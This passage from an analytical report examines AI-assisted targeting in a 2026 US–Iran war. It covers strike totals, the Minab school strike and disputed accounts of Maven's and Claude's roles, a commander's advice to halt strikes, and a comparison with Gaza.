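| Surrender and a new leader | Khamenei is dead | His son Mojtaba succeeded him, and the two governments negotiated a preliminary deal |

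Even the physical results are uncertain. Estimates of Iran's stockpile before the war ranged from 2,500 to 6,000 missiles, so the third that escaped damage could be anywhere from about 830 to 2,000.

The one aim that never changed was to prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon, which Trump has repeatedly called his main goal. A designer could have encoded that aim, but the bombing had less visible effect on it than on the others.

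The other aims changed faster than a planning staff could follow. American staffs begin planning each day's air missions 72 hours ahead, so missions planned to suit the statement of 2 March would have flown on 5 March, one day before Trump demanded surrender. The two statements also require different targets. A promise to stop funding militias requires an Iranian government able to keep it, but a demand for a new leader makes members of that government targets.

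Presidents also say things in public to frighten an enemy or please voters. The written orders to Central Command are secret and may have been more consistent than the public statements. But a designer using only the public record would have found no single aim to encode, and no indication of how much of one aim Trump would give up for another.

### Thirteen thousand targets

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and a total of 13,000 after one month. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, attributes what is evidently the same total to a White House statement of 8 April that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Klare's version is better because it identifies the source and the period, and it gives an average of about 340 targets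 a day.

The defence analyst John Arquilla gives a higher rate of around 500 targets a day for the opening weeks. The two rates are compatible if the pace slowed. Twenty days at 500 a day would make 10,000 targets, leaving 3,000 for the other 18 days, or about 170 a day.

*The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) converts the rate of 500 targets a day into just under three minutes of thought per target. That calculation divides 24 hours by 500, as if one person reviewed every target in turn. Twenty officers, each reviewing for ten hours a day, would have 24 minutes per target. Nobody outside the military knows how many officers did this work, so the daily total cannot show how carefully they did it.

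The White House said its total included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. It said all the targets were legitimate, although The New York Times and others documented damage to civilian buildings.

Attacks on command and control, the category that includes the missile general's headquarters, could have left Iran unable to make a deal. Two of the language models used to forecast the war's first week produced warnings of something similar. But Iran had a new supreme leader and a preliminary agreement with Washington by mid-June, so the strikes did not remove everyone with the authority to negotiate. Nobody can observe whether Iran's former leaders would have agreed sooner or kept the agreement better.

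### From the June memorandum to the December standoff

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June meant to end the war. It left the nuclear programme for later talks, and fighting resumed almost immediately. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reports that on 27 June Iranian state media said Iran had attacked American sites in the Gulf in response to American strikes. Washington had accused Iran of attacking a cargo ship in the Strait of Hormuz.

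Negotiators met in Doha a few days later. The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that they returned to shipping and money, which they had supposedly settled two weeks earlier, and made no progress on the nuclear programme. Iran planned to charge ships a toll from mid-August. The understanding collapsed in July, and American forces bombed the area around the strait for about two weeks, until Trump ordered a pause on 24 July.

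Oman and Qatar then tried to arrange a compromise, but Iran insisted that ships use a route under its control, according to *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open* (Eichner and Ben Ari, 2026). *Why Iran is fighting to keep Hormuz at center of US negotiations* (Al-Monitor, 2026) describes the United States as seeking a broader deal in August, while Iran called the strait the only issue under discussion.

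By the end of that month, Trump had repeatedly said that the war was won or that a deal was nearly complete, but there was still no way out of the war, according to *After six months of war in Iran* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC15. A decision aid that took its termination criteria from the president's statements would have more than once recorded the war as over.

In September the negotiators discussed a deal in stages, starting with Iran reopening the strait and the United States lifting its naval blockade of Iran. According to MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026), a Reuters report based on Iranian, regional and Western sources, the main obstacle was that neither side wanted to give up its leverage first, and each needed concessions it could trust to last.

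This is close to a textbook commitment problem. A staged deal helps because a side cheated at the first stage has not yet given up everything. Both forms of pressure are also easy to restore. Iran said in November that it could reopen the strait in two days, according to Euronews' *Iran says it can reopen Hormuz in two days* (2026), and it could probably close it again as fast. That makes the first concession less risky for Iran but gives the United States less reason to believe the concession will last.

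Both governments sounded hopeful about their talks in early November. Iran called the negotiations "intensive" in The New Indian Express' *Iran says in 'intensive' negotiations with US to avert war* (2026), and the United States reported "progress" in Gulf News' *US signals 'progress' in talks with Iran to avert renewed war* (2026). A month later the talks had stalled. On 4 December Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until the United States met seven demands, according to Israel National News' *Iran challenges Trump over Hormuz, refuses to back down on seven demands* (2026).

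ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, and that the blockade remained in place. British maritime authorities recorded six incidents involving tankers in the region between 4 and 6 December and classified five as attacks. The war has therefore produced an agreement and several pauses, but no settlement.

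### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing mostly children.

Reported death tolls differ, and the later ones are lower. In the spring, Klare reported more than 170 dead, and Forecast International's *AI in Iran* reported at least 175. Arquilla later gave the toll as 150 and O'Connor as 156, and both counts include 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

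The cause of the strike is clearer than its toll. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. Forecast International, summarising a New York Times analysis, says a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. But the strike relied on Defense Intelligence Agency information that still showed the building as part of the base.

Шафирко (2026), *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*, a Russian state outlet's summary of a Bloomberg report, says that an intelligence analyst noticed the change years before the war and recorded it in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database from which the military chose targets, so commanders never received the note.

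Accounts of AI's part in the strike conflict:

- In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to people, as Klare reports.
- In September, Bloomberg reported on an internal Pentagon review that the department has not released. By the account in Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter, investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.
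- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes.
- In October, David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

These accounts may all be partly true. Maven could have recommended the site because someone had left a wrong entry in the database, and an officer could then have approved it without checking. It is fairly well established that the United States carried out the strike and that its information was about a decade old. The public does not know whether Maven put the school on the target list or passed on an older entry, how long anyone spent reviewing it, or whether a slower staff would have caught the mistake.

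Some early reports blamed Anthropic's Claude in particular. Forecast International considers this inaccurate because, by its account, Claude does not detect objects in Maven's images or recommend targets directly. It admits that its description of the system is partly speculative. Klare describes a larger role for Claude, saying that commanders use it with Maven to generate and rank target lists.

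The Pentagon could resolve much of this by publishing its findings. Members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). The findings were still secret in late November.

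Armed forces made such mistakes long before they had AI. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, who researches civilian casualties, told O'Connor that harm to civilians often comes from assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies what staffs already do. He worries more about whether anyone checks the results than about whether a person or a machine decides.

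In political software, a warning that a general is talking to mediators would be like the analyst's note, a fact that one person knows and that contradicts the official record. The fact in Minab was much easier to confirm, since a current photograph could show a school, but it still did not reach the people choosing targets. A field for mediation contacts would need a working link to the target database before its weighting could matter.

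The strike also did political damage. In November, after controversy over the American use of AI, Iran's ambassador told the UN Security Council that the technology increases the risks of escalation, miscalculation and civilian deaths. He would probably have condemned the war anyway, but the Minab strike made his case easier to argue.

### Admiral Cooper's advice to stop

In July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, recommended an end to the bombing around the strait. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) cites two people familiar with his position who spoke to Axios. Cooper said that two weeks of strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships and that his forces had already hit most of the campaign's targets. He saw no purpose in continuing this smaller campaign without a decision to return to major combat and strike the 20%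 of targets that remained from the spring.

Central Command had the means to continue. If the 13,000 targets struck in the spring were 80% of the target list, the list had about 16,250 entries and 3,250 were left. American forces could have struck those in about ten days at the spring's average rate. Cooper left the president to decide whether the country wanted a larger war.

This is what supporters of human control hope a commander will do. Trump had been leaning towards wider attacks, and advisers brought a new plan for strikes that day to the meeting on 24 July, but he ordered the pause. Cooper's advice was one of several influences. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned that interceptor missiles were running short, and Omani officials were travelling to Tehran for talks. Two regional officials said that the United States had paused the strikes to protect those talks. Nobody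 outside the room can tell which reason mattered most, and the published account of the advice comes from anonymous sources.

Cooper's reasoning also shows why running out of targets is a poor signal to stop striking. The length of the target list depends on the criteria for adding targets and how fast analysts can find them. If Maven had found another 500 boats and launchers that week, the list would not have run out, but the strait might have been no closer to opening. Iran needs only an occasional successful attack to keep most tankers away, and it was still attacking them in December.

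A better rule would compare what the next strike adds with what it costs. In the example of the depot and the commander, one percentage point on the chance of winning was worth as much as ten on the chance that a deal holds. Suppose that another strike on the coast adds 0.1 points to the chance of winning but takes 2 points off the chance that a deal holds, because it angers the mediators' hosts. The change in expected value is:

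0.1 − (2 ÷ 10) = −0.1

The attacker should stop, even with thousands of targets left. Conversely, a staff that has struck everything on its list could still gain a great deal by finding one hidden minelayer.

Other wars have produced the same complaint. O'Connor compares Cooper's report with remarks by General Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and Donald Rumsfeld during the war in Afghanistan. Slow staffs also run out of good targets, but faster software makes this happen sooner if the supply of targets is fixed, and may hide it if the software keeps finding more.

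### Was speed the problem?

Steve Feldstein told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". He thinks armed forces use these systems mainly to find as many valuable targets as possible, and that nobody has built them to assess whether more strikes bring success.

The system's makers and users judge it by the work it did. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) quotes Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, as saying that people would remember Iran as the first large combat operation that AI had made "substantially more productive". He described targeting as a large bureaucratic process that software helps to manage. Cooper praised the tools' speed. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had mostly done what their programmers intended, and that people may have been unable to keep up.

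Palantir's claim concerns a measure of performance, the amount of targeting work that a staff completes, while Feldstein is asking for a measure of effectiveness. Palantir has a commercial interest in the measure of performance. Both accounts are consistent with a campaign that hits 13,000 targets and leaves the strait closed. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, whom Forecast International cites, saw "operational excellence" in the campaign but no "causal mechanism" linking the targets to the aims of the war.

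The war does refute one idea, that striking enough targets quickly enough is sufficient for victory. A single clear counterexample can do that. It is much harder to show that the software made the outcome worse, because several other explanations are available:

- **Geography.** Iran could close a narrow strait with cheap weapons after losing most of its navy.
- **Iranian resolve.** A government that expects surrender to mean its own removal has every reason to hold out.
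- **Limits on force.** Retired general Kenneth McKenzie, a former head of Central Command, suggested seizing Kharg Island or using steady firepower to keep Iran from operating there and around the strait. The Jerusalem Post's *CENTCOM chief Brad Cooper's ups and downs* reports that Trump did not want to lose marines or do lasting damage to Iran's civilian economy.
- **The order of operations.** According to the same account, Cooper believed that his forces could not clear the strait until they had dealt with Iran's drones, missiles and large ships, which would take at least a month.
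- **The record of bombing.** Arquilla says that strategic air power failed "yet again", which means that it also failed before it had AI.

Trump's reluctance to damage the economy was a concern about the order after the war, and it limited what American forces attacked. This political aim came from the president and not, as far as anyone has reported, from the software.

A rough calculation shows how little one war can establish about Maven. Suppose that an air campaign of this kind fails to achieve its political aims 70% of the time without such software. One theory holds that the software makes no difference, and another that it raises the failure rate to 80%. A person who begins by thinking the two theories equally likely, and then sees one failure, should give the second a probability of:

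0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7) = 0.53

The person's estimate has risen from 50% to 53%. These figures are invented, but a failure that was likely anyway is always weak evidence about its cause.

The June 2025 war is the nearest comparison case. It involved the same countries, had narrower aims and ended in a ceasefire within two weeks, but it did not produce a settlement either. Comparing the two wars doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because Central Command was already using Maven by then.

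Records from inside the headquarters would provide more useful evidence than another war would. If the target lists from early March and late June ranked the same kinds of target highest, despite a peace memorandum in between, Feldstein's explanation would look much stronger. If the lists differed in ways that diplomats had asked for, the failure would have to have another cause.

### Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza is the other recent campaign in which an air force used AI to find targets quickly. The Israeli military said it struck about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or around 430 a day. That is somewhat faster than the American average in Iran, and Gaza is less than a four-thousandth of Iran's size. Arquilla blames the tens of thousands of civilian deaths partly on officers who deferred to Gospel's recommendations, but Israel's rules on acceptable civilian harm and Gaza's dense population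 would have made heavy bombing deadly with any targeting system.

The aims conflicted in Gaza as well. Israel wanted to destroy Hamas and recover the hostages Hamas held, but it needed someone in Hamas with the authority to release them. A target ranking based only on destroying Hamas would have worked against recovering the hostages. Fighting stopped under a negotiated exchange in January 2025, resumed in March and stopped again under another agreement in October.

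The wars in Gaza and Iran both had a high rate of strikes without a settlement, but they are not independent tests of AI targeting. In Gaza, Israel fought on the ground against an armed group that hid among civilians, while the United States fought Iran, a large state, mainly from the air and sea. Israel was also a party to both wars and shares intelligence and ideas about air power with the United States, so a common strategy could explain the similar results just as well as common software.
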